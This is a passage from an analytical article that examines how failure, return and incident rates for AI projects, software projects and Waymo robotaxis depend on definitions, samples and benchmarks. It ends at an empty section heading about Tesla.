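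Writers still cite predictions as if they were measurements. *What Went Wrong with Data Lakes?* (2026), a paper on systems for storing large amounts of company data, cites Gartner's 2024 prediction that 80% of data and analytics governance initiatives would fail by 2027. It compares this with a reported failure rate of 85% for big data projects in 2017 and concludes that the numbers "have not improved". The paper appeared in June 2026, before the period covered by the prediction had ended.

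### The 87% that never reach production

The claim that 87% of data science projects never reach production goes back to a VentureBeat (2019) article about a conference panel with Deborah Leff of IBM and Chris Chapo of the clothing company Gap. The writer, not a panelist, asks why "only 13% of data science projects" make it into production, and gives no source for the number. Chapo may have mentioned it on stage, since the article later paraphrases his advice on how to "avoid becoming one of the 87%", but there the 87% seem to be companies rather than projects.

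Other surveys contain a 13% figure that someone could have misremembered. BigDATAwire (2015) reported on a Capgemini survey in which 13% of 226 executives had moved their big data systems into full-scale production, which is a share of executives rather than of projects. KDnuggets' *Models Are Rarely Deployed* reports that 13% of data scientists in a 2017 survey by the research firm Rexer Analytics said their models were always deployed. That survey had 1,123 respondents from 91 countries (Rexer, 2018, *A Decade of Surveying Analytic Professionals*). Nobody has shown that the 87% came from either survey.

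If Rexer's result is the origin, the mistake was large, because data scientists who don't always deploy their models may still deploy most of them. Suppose 100 data scientists build ten models each. Thirteen deploy all ten, and the other 87 deploy nine. Only 13% always deploy their models, but 913 of the 1,000 models, or 91%, are in use.

In The Next Web's *Why 90% of machine learning models never hit the market* (2021), the figure became "around 90 percent of machine learning models". The change from projects to models matters more than the rounding. Kahn describes customers of Sengupta's company who trained hundreds of models and picked the best one. A project that trains 200 models and deploys one has a failure rate of 99.5% if failures are counted by model and 0% if they are counted by project. OpsMatters' *Why 87% of AI/ML Projects Never Make It Into Production* presents the figure as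 something "research has found". *How Data Science Projects Fail (and What Developers Can Do Differently)* attributes it to a "2023 VentureBeat Industry Report", although it came from a writer's earlier, unsourced question.

There is better evidence that many models go unused. In the KDnuggets poll, most data scientists said that no more than 20% of the models they had meant to deploy were in use. ZDNET reports a later Rexer survey in which 43% of respondents said that at least 80% of their new models fail to deploy. Both results are shares of respondents rather than models, and the respondents gave estimates from memory. People who answer such a poll may also have had more trouble than most. Still, the results make it plausible that in many organisations most new models never reach production.

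Reaching production is also a weak test of success. Chapo told the conference about a Gap algorithm that worked out how many clothes of each size to stock. An engineer rewrote it and put it into use, and the company then discovered that it had been broken for three and a half years. A LinkedIn team led by Bojinov launched a tool that could cut an analysis from days to a few hours, but hardly anyone used it at first. Both projects would count among the successful 13%. Conversely, a drug company employee interviewed in Packt's *Why AI projects fail* points out that more than 80% of vaccines fail and argues that a project has not necessarily failed if its model stays out of production.

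### Cancelled by the end of 2027

Gartner's best-known recent forecast, from June 2025, is that companies will cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects, which build AI agents, by the end of 2027. Outsourcing Today's *Gartner predicts over 40% of Agentic AI projects will be canceled* lists rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls as the expected reasons. Gartner analyst Anushree Verma called most of these projects early experiments or proofs of concept, driven mostly by hype. The announcement cites a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, which could show what companies were doing then but not how many projects they would cancel over the next three years.

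The National CIO Review's headline *Gartner Predicts Most Agentic AI Projects Will Fail by 2027* changed Gartner's "over 40%" to "most" and "canceled" to "fail". A company may cancel a project because a supplier has started to offer the same function cheaply. Stopping early can also save a lot of money, as with a dropped pilot. Gartner (2024) estimated that deploying generative AI costs between $5 million and $20 million, depending on the approach. Conversely, a company may never cancel a useless system that has a powerful sponsor.

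The forecast will be hard to check even in 2028 unless Gartner specifies which projects it meant. Suppose companies had started 100 projects by mid-2025 and cancelled 40 of them, then started another 100 in 2027 and cancelled 10 before the year ended. The cancellation rate would be 40% for the older projects and 25% for all 200.

An earlier forecast had the same weakness. In July 2024, Gartner predicted that companies would abandon 30% of generative AI projects after proof of concept by the end of 2025. Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* puts the share at 50% or more "by the end of last year", probably meaning 2025. If so, the forecast was too low. This time, Gartner itself wrote "fail" in the title and "abandoned" in the text.

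In a more recent survey of 782 leaders in IT infrastructure and operations, published in April 2026, Gartner (2026) found that 28% of AI use cases fully succeeded and met expectations for return on investment and 20% failed outright, leaving 52% in between. Of the leaders, 77% had at least one success. The survey does not test the agentic forecast, because it covers AI in general and measures success instead of cancellation.

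| What counts as failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| A use case that fails outright | 20% |
| A leader without a single successful use case | 23% |
| A use case that does not fully succeed | 72% |

A headline writer could take any of these figures from the same answers. Defining success as survival would give another rate. Gartner (2025) found that 45% of organisations with high AI maturity keep their AI projects running for at least three years. By that definition, a profitable system that its owner replaces with a better one after two years counts as a failure.

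### The Standish reports on software

Software projects had a well-known failure rate long before AI projects did. In 1994 the Standish Group, a US research firm, published the first of its CHAOS reports, which divide projects into three classes. A project succeeds if it finishes on time and on budget with all the features originally specified. It is "challenged" if it finishes late, over budget or with fewer features, and it fails if the organisation cancels it. *Software Process Models and Analysis on Failure of Software Development Projects* (2013) gives the series up to 2009, and *A Brief History of the Waterfall Model* (2025) gives the 1994 figure for challenged projects.

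| Year | Succeeded | Challenged | Failed | Challenged or failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16% | 53% | 31% | 84% |
| 1996 | 27% | 33% | 40% | 73% |
| 1998 | 26% | 46% | 28% | 74% |
| 2000 | 28% | 49% | 23% | 72% |
| 2002 | 34% | 51% | 15% | 66% |
| 2004 | 29% | 53% | 18% | 71% |
| 2009 | 32% | 44% | 24% | 68% |

Counting every project outside the first class as a failure gives a failure rate of 84% for 1994, close to the figures now cited for AI projects.

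Two groups of researchers published detailed criticisms. Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2006) examined the 1994 report's claim that costs overran by 189% on average. They found much smaller overruns in comparable surveys and suspected that Standish's way of choosing projects favoured failed projects. They concluded that 189% was probably much too high for typical projects of the 1990s.

Eveleens and Verhoef (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, objected to the report's definition of project success because it compares a project with its forecast and penalises errors in only one direction. In a hypothetical example, two teams build the same system for the same cost, on time and with every feature. If one team had forecast a lower cost and the other a higher one, only the first team's project would not count as a success.

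| | Accurate forecast | Inflated forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast cost | $1.00 million | $1.80 million |
| Actual cost | $1.02 million | $1.02 million |
| Error in the forecast | 2% too low | 76% too high |
| Standish class | Challenged | Succeeded |

The more accurate forecaster gets a lower success rate, so a manager whose bonus depended on that rate would soon learn to ask for more money and time than the work needed.

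Even an industry with unbiased forecasts would have a low success rate under this definition. If a finished project is equally likely to beat or miss its forecast on cost, time and features, and the three are independent, ½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5% of projects succeed. If projects always beat or miss all three forecasts together, 50% succeed. Among the projects that Standish did not class as failed, the success rate was 16 ÷ 69 = 23% in 1994 and 32 ÷ 76 = 42% in 2009. Both rates are within that range, so we can't tell from them whether the forecasts were biased.

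A failure rate also can't show how badly projects missed their targets. *Double Whammy* (2013) lists a 2003 survey of 421 projects in which 16% succeeded and the average cost overrun was 18%. Standish's 2002 data, which it also lists, has about twice the success rate (34%) but more than twice the overrun (43%).

There is still evidence of serious problems in software projects. *A Brief History of the Waterfall Model* acknowledges that the Standish reports may have exaggerated them, but it also cites a review of more than 5,400 large IT projects, which on average ran 45% over budget and delivered 56% less value than predicted.

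The definition suits AI projects even less than ordinary software. A column published by the operations research society INFORMS (2024) argues that successful data science projects eventually become software projects, so the record of software projects is relevant to them. But Bojinov describes an earlier stage in which data scientists keep trying data and models until they reach the accuracy they want or drop the project. They can't know beforehand exactly what accuracy is achievable. If a team promised a fraud detector that would catch 95% of cases and delivered one that catches 93%, the project would be "challenged", however much money it saved.

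The Standish series can also be used to check RAND's claim that AI projects fail at twice the rate of other IT projects. If 80% of AI projects fail, the claim implies a 40% failure rate for other IT projects, but in the table failed projects reach 40% only in 1996. In the 2009 figures, which are closer to Bojinov's "decade ago", 24% of software projects were cancelled and 68% were either cancelled or challenged. AI's 80% is 3.3 times the first figure and 1.2 times the second. Which comparison is appropriate depends on the definition of failure behind the 80%, which neither RAND nor Bojinov gives.

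## What business surveys count as success and as an incident

The publishers of recent business surveys usually state whom they asked and what they asked, whereas neither is known for the estimates behind the 80% failure rate. Even so, in surveys published in 2025 and 2026, the share of respondents reporting some benefit from AI ranges from 6% to 80%, and the share reporting that something went wrong ranges from 8% to 99%.

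### Four surveys of returns

In the survey by Wharton Human-AI Research and GBK Collective, 74% of senior decision-makers at large US companies reported a positive return on generative AI. In McKinsey's annual survey the same summer, only 39% of respondents said AI had any effect on earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT), a standard measure of profit (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2025*, 2025). A year later, McKinsey put the share at 37%. S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) covers how many projects organisations give up.

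| | Wharton Human-AI Research and GBK Collective | Singla and colleagues | McKinsey, 2026 | S&P Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of count | Respondent, answering for a company | Respondent, answering for an organisation | Respondent, answering for an organisation | Company |
| Question | Return so far on generative AI | Effect of AI on EBIT | Effect of AI on EBIT | Percentage of AI proofs of concept dropped before production |
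| Criterion | Any positive return | Any effect | Any positive effect | More than half dropped |
| Time window | To date | None given with the result | None given with the result | None |
| Who answered | Senior decision-makers at US companies with over 1,000 staff | People at all levels, worldwide | People at all levels, 97 countries | Mid-level and senior staff, North America and Europe |
| Sample | 801 | 1,993 | 1,719 | 1,006 |
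| Dates | June to July 2025 | June to July 2025 | May to June 2026 | October to November 2024 |
| Sponsor | Wharton | McKinsey | McKinsey | S&P Global |
| Result | 74% | 39% | 37% | 42% |

The drop from 39% to 37% is too small to distinguish from chance in samples of this size, and McKinsey reasonably treats the share as unchanged.

The Wharton result depends on how undecided answers are counted. In the survey, 3% of respondents reported a negative return, 9% called it neutral and 12% said it was too early to tell. The failure rate is therefore 3% if failure means losing money, and about 26% if it means anything short of a positive return. Excluding those who said it was too early would raise the success rate from 74% to 84%. This choice matters most for companies with revenues of at least $2 billion, the biggest in the survey, where 57% of respondents reported a positive return and 25% said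 it was too early to tell.

The same answers to McKinsey's survey can also produce very different success rates, depending on how success is defined. Its analysts define "high performers" as respondents who attribute at least 5% of EBIT to AI and describe its value as significant. About 6% of respondents qualified in either year. Counting everyone else as a failure gives a failure rate of 94%, almost the same as the 95% that the MIT NANDA report made famous, but the two figures measure different things. Most of McKinsey's 94% use AI, and many report some gain in earnings.

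### How a good return can leave earnings unchanged

A manager can correctly judge that an AI tool has a positive return while the company correctly finds no effect on earnings. Suppose a company with an EBIT of $200 million spends $1 million a year on an AI tool, and the manager in charge values its benefits at $1.5 million. The return is 50%, but if all the benefits reach the accounts, EBIT rises by only $0.5 million, or 0.25%. The loss of one medium-sized customer could easily hide that increase.

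The benefits may also never appear in the company's accounts. If half of the $1.5 million is staff time that the company does not turn into lower costs or higher sales, the tool brings in $0.75 million and costs $1 million. EBIT falls by $0.25 million, although staff work faster and the manager still calculates a 50% return. Similar cases may be common. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 80% of respondents who use AI at work said that it had improved their own productivity, more than twice the share who saw an effect on EBIT.

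A project can also raise EBIT before it has earned back its cost. A company might spend $10 million on a system and spread the cost over five years in its accounts, at $2 million a year. If the system saves $3 million a year, EBIT rises by $1 million in the first year. But by the end of that year the company has recovered only $3 million of its $10 million, so a manager could truthfully report a negative return to date.

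When Singla and colleagues asked whether AI had changed profitability over the past year, 36% of respondents said it had improved, 36% saw no effect, 2% said it had worsened and 26% didn't know. Among those with an opinion, about half reported an improvement. Subtracting the 36% from 100% to get a failure rate wrongly counts the "don't know" answers as failures.

### What the positive returns rest on

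The Wharton survey asked respondents to judge the return "based on internal conversations with colleagues and senior leadership". Those conversations may have included detailed accounts, or only a general impression that the tools were working well.

Of the 748 respondents whose organisations measure the return on generative AI, 46% (about 344 people, or 43% of the full sample) said that their organisation tracks profits or losses specific to it. About 593 respondents reported a positive return, so at least 249 of them, or 31% of the full sample, did so without reporting that their organisation tracks profits or losses specific to generative AI.

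Some respondents probably had other good evidence, since 42% of the 748 said that their organisations assess gains in efficiency. The most common measure, at 47%, was employee engagement or productivity, for which the survey gave clicks and hours of use as examples. Hours of use show that people have adopted a tool, but they can also be high because the tool is slow. Even the highest rating, a "significantly positive" return, did not require a financial gain, because the survey also counted major operational improvements.

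Answers also differed by seniority. Among vice-presidents and more senior executives, 81% reported a positive return, compared with 69% of managers and directors. For significantly positive returns, the shares were 45% and 27%. Executives may see more of the accounts, or they may be defending budgets that they approved. The survey can't show which, but a sample with a higher proportion of executives would have produced a higher headline figure.

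The wording of a question can affect results more than seniority does. In 2025, McKinsey asked about individual uses of AI and combined the answers for each business function. Of respondents whose organisations used AI in marketing and sales, 67% reported that it had raised revenue there. In 2026, McKinsey asked about the function as a whole, and the share was 37%. The share reporting cost savings also fell, from between 44% and 56% across functions in 2025 to between 25% and 41% in 2026. Under the older method, one successful use was probably enough for a function to count. McKinsey notes the change beneath its charts, but a reader who compared only the percentages could conclude that the benefits of AI had fallen sharply.

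### Projects that companies abandon

S&P Global asked respondents what percentage of AI proofs of concept (early tests of whether an idea works) their organisation drops before production. The share of companies that drop most of them rose from 17% to 42% in a year, and the average organisation drops 46%. The question covered AI in general, not only generative AI.

None of these figures is the share of all projects that companies dropped. Suppose one company tests four ideas and drops three, while another tests 100 and drops 30:

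| What is counted | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that dropped most of their projects | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Average share dropped per company | (75% + 30%) ÷ 2 | 52.5% |
| Projects dropped | 33 of 104 | 32% |

The share of companies above a threshold can also jump when their behaviour barely changes. If ten companies each went from dropping 49% of their projects to 51%, the share dropping most of their projects would rise from 0% to 100%. The increase from 17% to 42% could therefore exaggerate how much companies' behaviour changed, although it is too large to ignore.

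Capgemini's 88% also includes unfinished pilots, so the 46% does not show that companies have become better at AI since 2023.

S&P Global calls the abandoned projects failures and links their rise to the rapid spread of generative AI. Yet 76% of organisations in the same survey reported that generative AI had a positive impact on revenue growth. Both can be true, because a company can drop half its experiments and still profit from the rest. By a stricter measure, 46% of organisations reported no "strong positive impact" on any of seven objectives, such as efficiency, revenue or customer satisfaction.

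*Responsible enterprise AI in the agentic era* (2025) is a survey by Infosys Knowledge Institute, the research arm of an Indian technology services company. It reports that fewer than a quarter of AI implementations had delivered some business value, and nearly 40% had been cancelled or had missed their objectives. More than a third were in neither group, perhaps because they were still under way. The failure rate is just under 40% if those projects are not counted as failures and more than 75% if they are.

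### Four surveys of things going wrong

Surveys of AI incidents differ even more than surveys of returns. Using the OECD definition, Stanford HAI reports that 8% of organisations had AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025. McKinsey, which runs the survey with Stanford HAI, also describes it in *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). In McKinsey's larger annual survey for 2025, 51% of respondents reported at least one "negative consequence" of using AI, according to IDM's trade article *McKinsey*.

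In the Infosys survey, 95% of executives reported an incident. The highest figure is 99%, the share of organisations that reported financial losses from AI-related risks in *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, a survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY.

| | Stanford HAI and McKinsey | McKinsey's 2025 survey, as told by IDM | Infosys Knowledge Institute | EY |
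|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of count | Organisation | Respondent, answering for an organisation | Respondent, answering for a company | Organisation |
| Question | Has it had AI incidents, and how many? | Has it had negative consequences from AI? | Which kinds of AI incident has it had? | Has it lost money through AI-related risks? |
| Criterion | Harm under the OECD definition | Any negative consequence | Any of eight listed problems | Any financial loss |
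| Time window | None given; results labelled by year | Past year | Past two years | None given |
| Who answered | People responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment | People at all levels | Directors and top executives | Top executives |
| Sample | About 500 in the latest round | 1,993 in the full survey | 1,502 | 975 |
| Dates of latest round | December 2025 to January 2026 | June to July 2025 | March to April 2025 | August to September 2025 |
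| Sponsor | Stanford HAI and McKinsey | McKinsey | Infosys | EY |
| Result | 8% | 51% | 95% | 99% |

The questions in the table are paraphrases. The time window for the 51%, the past year, comes from IT Brief UK.

### A rise among about 40 organisations

Stanford HAI writes that surveyed organisations "reported an increase in the number of AI-related incidents". McKinsey, describing the same survey, calls the frequency of incidents "stable". McKinsey is referring to the share of organisations that reported incidents, which stayed at 8%, while Stanford HAI is referring to how many incidents those organisations had.

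The last column estimates how many organisations each percentage represents in the latest round. For example, 8 per cent of about 500 organisations is about 40.

| Incidents per affected organisation | 2024 | 2025 | Approximate number, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 42% | 29% | 12 |
| 3 to 5 | 30% | 50% | 20 |
| 6 to 9 | 13% | 13% | 5 |
| 10 or more | 11% | 8% | 3 |
| Unknown | 5% | 0% | 0 |

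The rise from 30% to 50% in the share of organisations with three to five incidents is therefore based on about 20 organisations in that group in the latest round. If the earlier round was the same size, the group had about 12 organisations then. A 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about one percentage point to a rise of 41, so the increase may be real, but it could also be due to chance.

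The total number of incidents may not have risen at all, because the share of organisations with ten or more fell. A rough average takes the middle of each range, leaves out the unknown answers and assumes a number for the top group:

| Assumed average in the group with 10 or more | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 incidents | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| 15 incidents | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 20 incidents | 5.2 | 5.0 |

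The average per affected organisation hardly changes under any of these assumptions, and the share of affected organisations did not change. McKinsey's "stable" is the better description of the survey, though not a precise one. With about 500 organisations, the 8% could plausibly be between 6% and 11%, and the share answering "unknown" rose from 3% to 5%.

Both publishers also report that confidence in handling incidents has fallen. The share of affected organisations rating their response as excellent dropped from 28% to 18%. The 18% in the latest round is about seven organisations.

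The survey suggests that few incidents become public. Forty of the 500 organisations sampled, with a little over four incidents each, would have had about 170 in total. If the answers cover roughly a year, that is nearly half as many as the 362 incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded worldwide in 2025.

### How much a common definition would explain

McKinsey's two figures, 8% and 51%, are the easiest to compare. Many negative consequences would not be incidents under the OECD definition, which requires actual harm. If a chatbot gives an employee the wrong sales figure and a colleague corrects it before anyone acts on it, the error is a negative consequence but probably not an incident.

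Inaccuracy was the most common consequence, reported by 30% of respondents. Excluding all of them would still leave 21%, so removing inaccuracy alone can't reduce the 51% to 8%, though other reported consequences could fail the OECD test too. Better knowledge among respondents to the 51% survey seems unlikely to explain the rest of the gap, because the 8% survey went to people responsible for AI governance and risk, who should hear about more incidents than the average employee.

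Infosys used a list of eight problems: privacy violations, systemic failures, inaccurate or harmful predictions, ethical violations, lack of explainability, bias, regulatory noncompliance and security breaches. Lack of explainability, meaning people can't tell why a system gave a result, is a weakness that does not by itself harm anyone. Between 27% and 33% of respondents chose each problem, and 95% chose at least one.

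The more problems a survey lists, the more companies will almost certainly report at least one. If each problem affects 30% of companies independently, asking about one problem gives 30%, asking about four gives 76% and asking about eight gives 94%. The last figure is almost exactly Infosys's result. Real problems should tend to cluster in badly run companies, which would lower the total, so the close match is slightly suspicious. The same pattern would appear if many respondents ticked two or three boxes without much thought, although the match doesn't prove that they did.

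Definitions do not explain the whole gap. Privacy violations would normally count as violations of rights under the OECD definition, and 33% of Infosys's respondents reported them. The two-year window explains some of the difference. If the risk was the same in both years and independent between them, 33% over two years corresponds to about 18% in one year. That is still more than twice the 8%, and privacy violations are only one of the eight problems.

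The number of AI projects per company could explain much of the remaining difference between the Infosys and McKinsey surveys. In the Infosys survey, companies had worked on an average of 75 to 115 AI initiatives, depending on the size of their responsible AI team. If every project had a 3% chance of causing an incident, a company with 100 projects would have a 95% chance of at least one incident, and a company with three would have a 9% chance. The surveys could therefore both be accurate even if the risk per project were identical. McKinsey does not publish how many projects its respondents' organisations had, so this is only a possibility. But the share of organisations with an incident will tend to rise as companies take on more AI projects, even if the risk per project stays the same.

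EY's criterion is also broad in the kinds of risk it covers. The risks that most often affected organisations were noncompliance with AI regulations (57%), harm to sustainability goals (55%) and bias (53%). A company that missed its target for electricity use because of AI might report a financial loss from an AI-related risk even if no system malfunctioned. The OECD definition could cover environmental harm, but a missed target is not necessarily harm.

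### Who answered and what they could know

EY and Infosys both surveyed companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, so company size should explain little of the wide difference between their loss estimates. All of EY's respondents also had some responsibility for AI (Insurance Journal, 2025).

| | Infosys Knowledge Institute | EY |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | About $800,000 over two years | $4.4 million |
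| Companies that lost more than $1 million | 26% | 64% |

Infosys excluded fines, damage to reputation, and the costs of privacy, security and data breaches connected with data management. EY included losses related to regulation and possibly other costs that Infosys left out. Most companies have no account labelled "losses from AI", so an executive has to decide how much of the loss from a cancelled contract or a delayed product was due to AI. Two executives could reasonably give very different amounts.

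Ratings of severity are even harder to interpret. Among Infosys's respondents who rated the damage, 39% called it severe or extremely severe, which Infosys describes as threatening the company's existence. The average loss of $800,000 is at most 0.04% of these companies' revenue over two years. Damage to reputation could explain some of the gap between these ratings and the financial losses, and Infosys found higher severity ratings where it had occurred. Infosys also acknowledges that most of the AI projects were limited in scope and that the actual impact was often limited too. It seems unlikely that more than a third of these companies came close to collapse.

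Executives can also fail to report incidents because they may not know about every AI agent in their organisation. EY asked about "citizen developers", employees who build their own AI agents with simple tools. Of the organisations that allow this, only half had a clear view of what those employees were doing. Of those that prohibit it, 12% said they couldn't see whether it was happening anyway.

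EY also asked its respondents to match controls to five AI risks. Only 12% of them, and 6% of chief executives, got all five right. EY treats this as a reason for more training, but it also calls for caution about the 99% figure, because the people attributing losses to AI risks often could not identify how to control those risks.

Organisations that look hardest for problems may report the most. Infosys found that companies with more than 25 people working on responsible AI had 16% higher financial losses than those with smaller teams. Its explanation is that companies with larger teams run more projects and detect more incidents. Similarly, Alexander Sukharevsky of McKinsey told IT Brief UK that high performers report more negative consequences than others, probably because they use AI for more critical work, which needs closer monitoring.

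Recall could bias the results of the Infosys survey in either direction. Respondents had to remember two years of problems, and they may have forgotten minor ones or included earlier ones. A memorable failure may also make a respondent more willing to complete a survey about AI risk. A company could avoid part of the recall problem by answering from a log of incidents.

### What the sponsors sell

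Infosys and EY both sell help with the risks they measured. Infosys ends its report by recommending a central office for responsible AI and describing its own tools for scanning and protecting AI systems. EY reports that respondents with real-time monitoring of AI were 34% more likely to see improvements in revenue growth. This comparison makes governance look like a good investment, but the monitoring may not have caused the growth, because profitable companies can afford more monitoring.

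McKinsey also sells advice on AI governance, yet its survey with Stanford HAI produced the lowest figure of the four. A commercial interest therefore doesn't determine the result, but it is more likely to affect which problems a survey lists and which answers its report emphasizes. Infosys, for example, put its "astonishing" 95% in the executive summary and, several pages later, described the financial losses as relatively small.

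Figures this high are also of little use for tracking change. If 99% of EY's 975 organisations had losses, next year's share could rise by at most one percentage point, even if losses doubled. The size of the losses would be more informative if EY asked about it in the same way each year and stated the period covered.

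## Driverless cars: rates with a known denominator

Crash statistics for driverless cars avoid two of the main weaknesses of incident databases and business surveys. The law requires US companies to report crashes, and Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes how many miles its cars drive, so anyone can calculate a rate. But the rate still depends heavily on which crashes count. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 83% more often than human drivers under one definition and 68% less often under another.

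### Which crashes companies must report

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has collected reports on automated vehicles since 2021 under its Standing General Order. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, defines a crash as any physical impact with a road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. A car can count as involved in a crash without touching anything, for example if its braking contributes to a collision between two other cars. Companies must report a crash only if the automated system was on at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it.

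The order covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving under some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a person supervises.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a strike on a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
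| A tow truck removes a vehicle | Report within five days | No report |
| Damage over $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less | Monthly report if the car struck something or was the only vehicle | No report |

In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA expects about 5,425 reported crashes a year for automated driving systems and 3,704 for driver assistance. These totals can't show which technology is safer, because about 2,615 of the 5,425 are less serious crashes that makers of driver assistance don't have to report.

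The $1,000 threshold dates from the 2025 amendment. In an example from Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, another vehicle hits a driverless car and causes less than $1,000 in damage, with no serious consequences. The operator no longer has to report this crash. NHTSA wanted fewer reports of other drivers bumping into stationary cars, because minor collisions seldom gave it anything to act on. Consumer Reports (2025) objected that the amendment eliminated some reports but did little about companies that fail to report.

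The amendment also ended most duplicate reporting by companies involved in the same crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 described only 977 incidents. Both changes reduce the number of reports even if the number of crashes stays the same, so a chart that spans June 2025 could show a fall in crashes that didn't happen or hide a real rise. NHTSA keeps the data from earlier versions of the order in a separate archive. In May 2026 it decided to leave the order unchanged, and it plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

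The order requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, so the denominator of a crash rate depends on whether a company chooses to publish it. NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to make "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies.

### How the same cars can look safer or more dangerous

Teoh and colleagues work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group. They excluded incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, which left 736 incidents. They read the company's account of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%.

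Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver in this period and had 372 of the 736 crashes. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

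Teoh and colleagues published only the middle comparison; the other two are calculated from their counts. The top row is unfair to Waymo because it compares almost all its crashes, however minor, with only the human crashes that reached police records. The middle row is much fairer, and including the crashes coded "maybe" makes it cautious, but it relies on the researchers' judgement. Their judgements fit the other evidence, since the reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes they coded "yes" and 16% of those they coded "no".

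These counts also suggest how much the 2025 amendment could reduce the totals. In 528 of the 736 crashes (72%), the automated car was not the striking vehicle and the researchers thought the crash too minor for a police report. Many such crashes would no longer need a report, but others still would, because every strike on a pedestrian or cyclist must be reported and even a light knock can break an expensive sensor.

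### Waymo's 82%

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It largely avoids the problem of minor scrapes by counting only crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
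| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Counting airbags only in Waymo's own cars raises the reduction from 82% to 95%. One likely reason is that other drivers often run into the back of a Waymo, which can set off the airbag in their car but not in the Waymo. Of the roughly 80 crashes in which an airbag deployed, 34 were front-to-rear collisions.

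The figure for serious injuries is the least certain because it corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even if the benchmark is exactly right, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

A combined figure can also hide recent changes. Waymo (2026) reported the same 82% reduction in injuries three months earlier, when the total was about 220 million miles. If its cars had caused injuries at twice their usual rate over the next 51 million miles, the combined reduction would have fallen only to about 79%.

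### How the human benchmark works

Nobody records human driving as closely as Waymo records its own, so its researchers build the human rate in four steps:

1. They take police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
2. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes and divide by the miles that people drove there. In 2022, 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the United States involved 10.5 million vehicles, which gives 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing the 1.9 with Waymo's rate would make human drivers look much safer than they are, because each Waymo in a crash counts once.
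3. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.
4. For injuries only, they correct for crashes that nobody reports to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so they divide the police-reported rate by 0.68.

The correction raises the injury benchmark from about 2.56 to 3.77 per million miles. Without it, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The 74% figure would probably be unfair to Waymo, which has to report nearly all its injury crashes. But the 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the share may differ in its cities. The benchmarks for airbags and serious injuries have no such correction.

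Waymo's crash data may also have a small gap. Waymo states that companies must report every crash with an alleged injury. On a plain reading, however, the amended order exempts such a crash if another vehicle hits the company's car, the damage is $1,000 or less and nobody goes to hospital. If Waymo leaves these crashes out, its injury rate since June 2025 is slightly too low.

Weighting by location may matter more than correcting for unreported crashes. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated a human rate of 1.27. The correction accounts for a factor of about 1.5, which leaves a factor of 3.6. Most of that probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area without weighting toward the busy districts where robotaxis operate. The choice of benchmark also affects comparisons between cities.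 Waymo's injury rates in San Francisco and Phoenix are similar, at 0.67 and 0.56, but the reductions are 90% and 71% because the San Francisco benchmark is more than three times as high as the Phoenix one.

Despite these differences, Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer injury crashes overall, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. To correct for the same mismatch in reporting, they removed minor incidents from Waymo's side, whereas Waymo added unreported crashes to the human side. The similar results are good evidence that the reduction is large, although the two analyses are not fully independent because both use Waymo's mileage and crash reports.

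Some of the reduction comes from empty cars. Of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved a Waymo with nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by a similar amount.

The human benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That is appropriate for comparing robotaxis with today's traffic, but Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this benchmark does not make a car "safe". A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would require the number of miles they drive, which nobody knows.

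### Tesla's different crash definition

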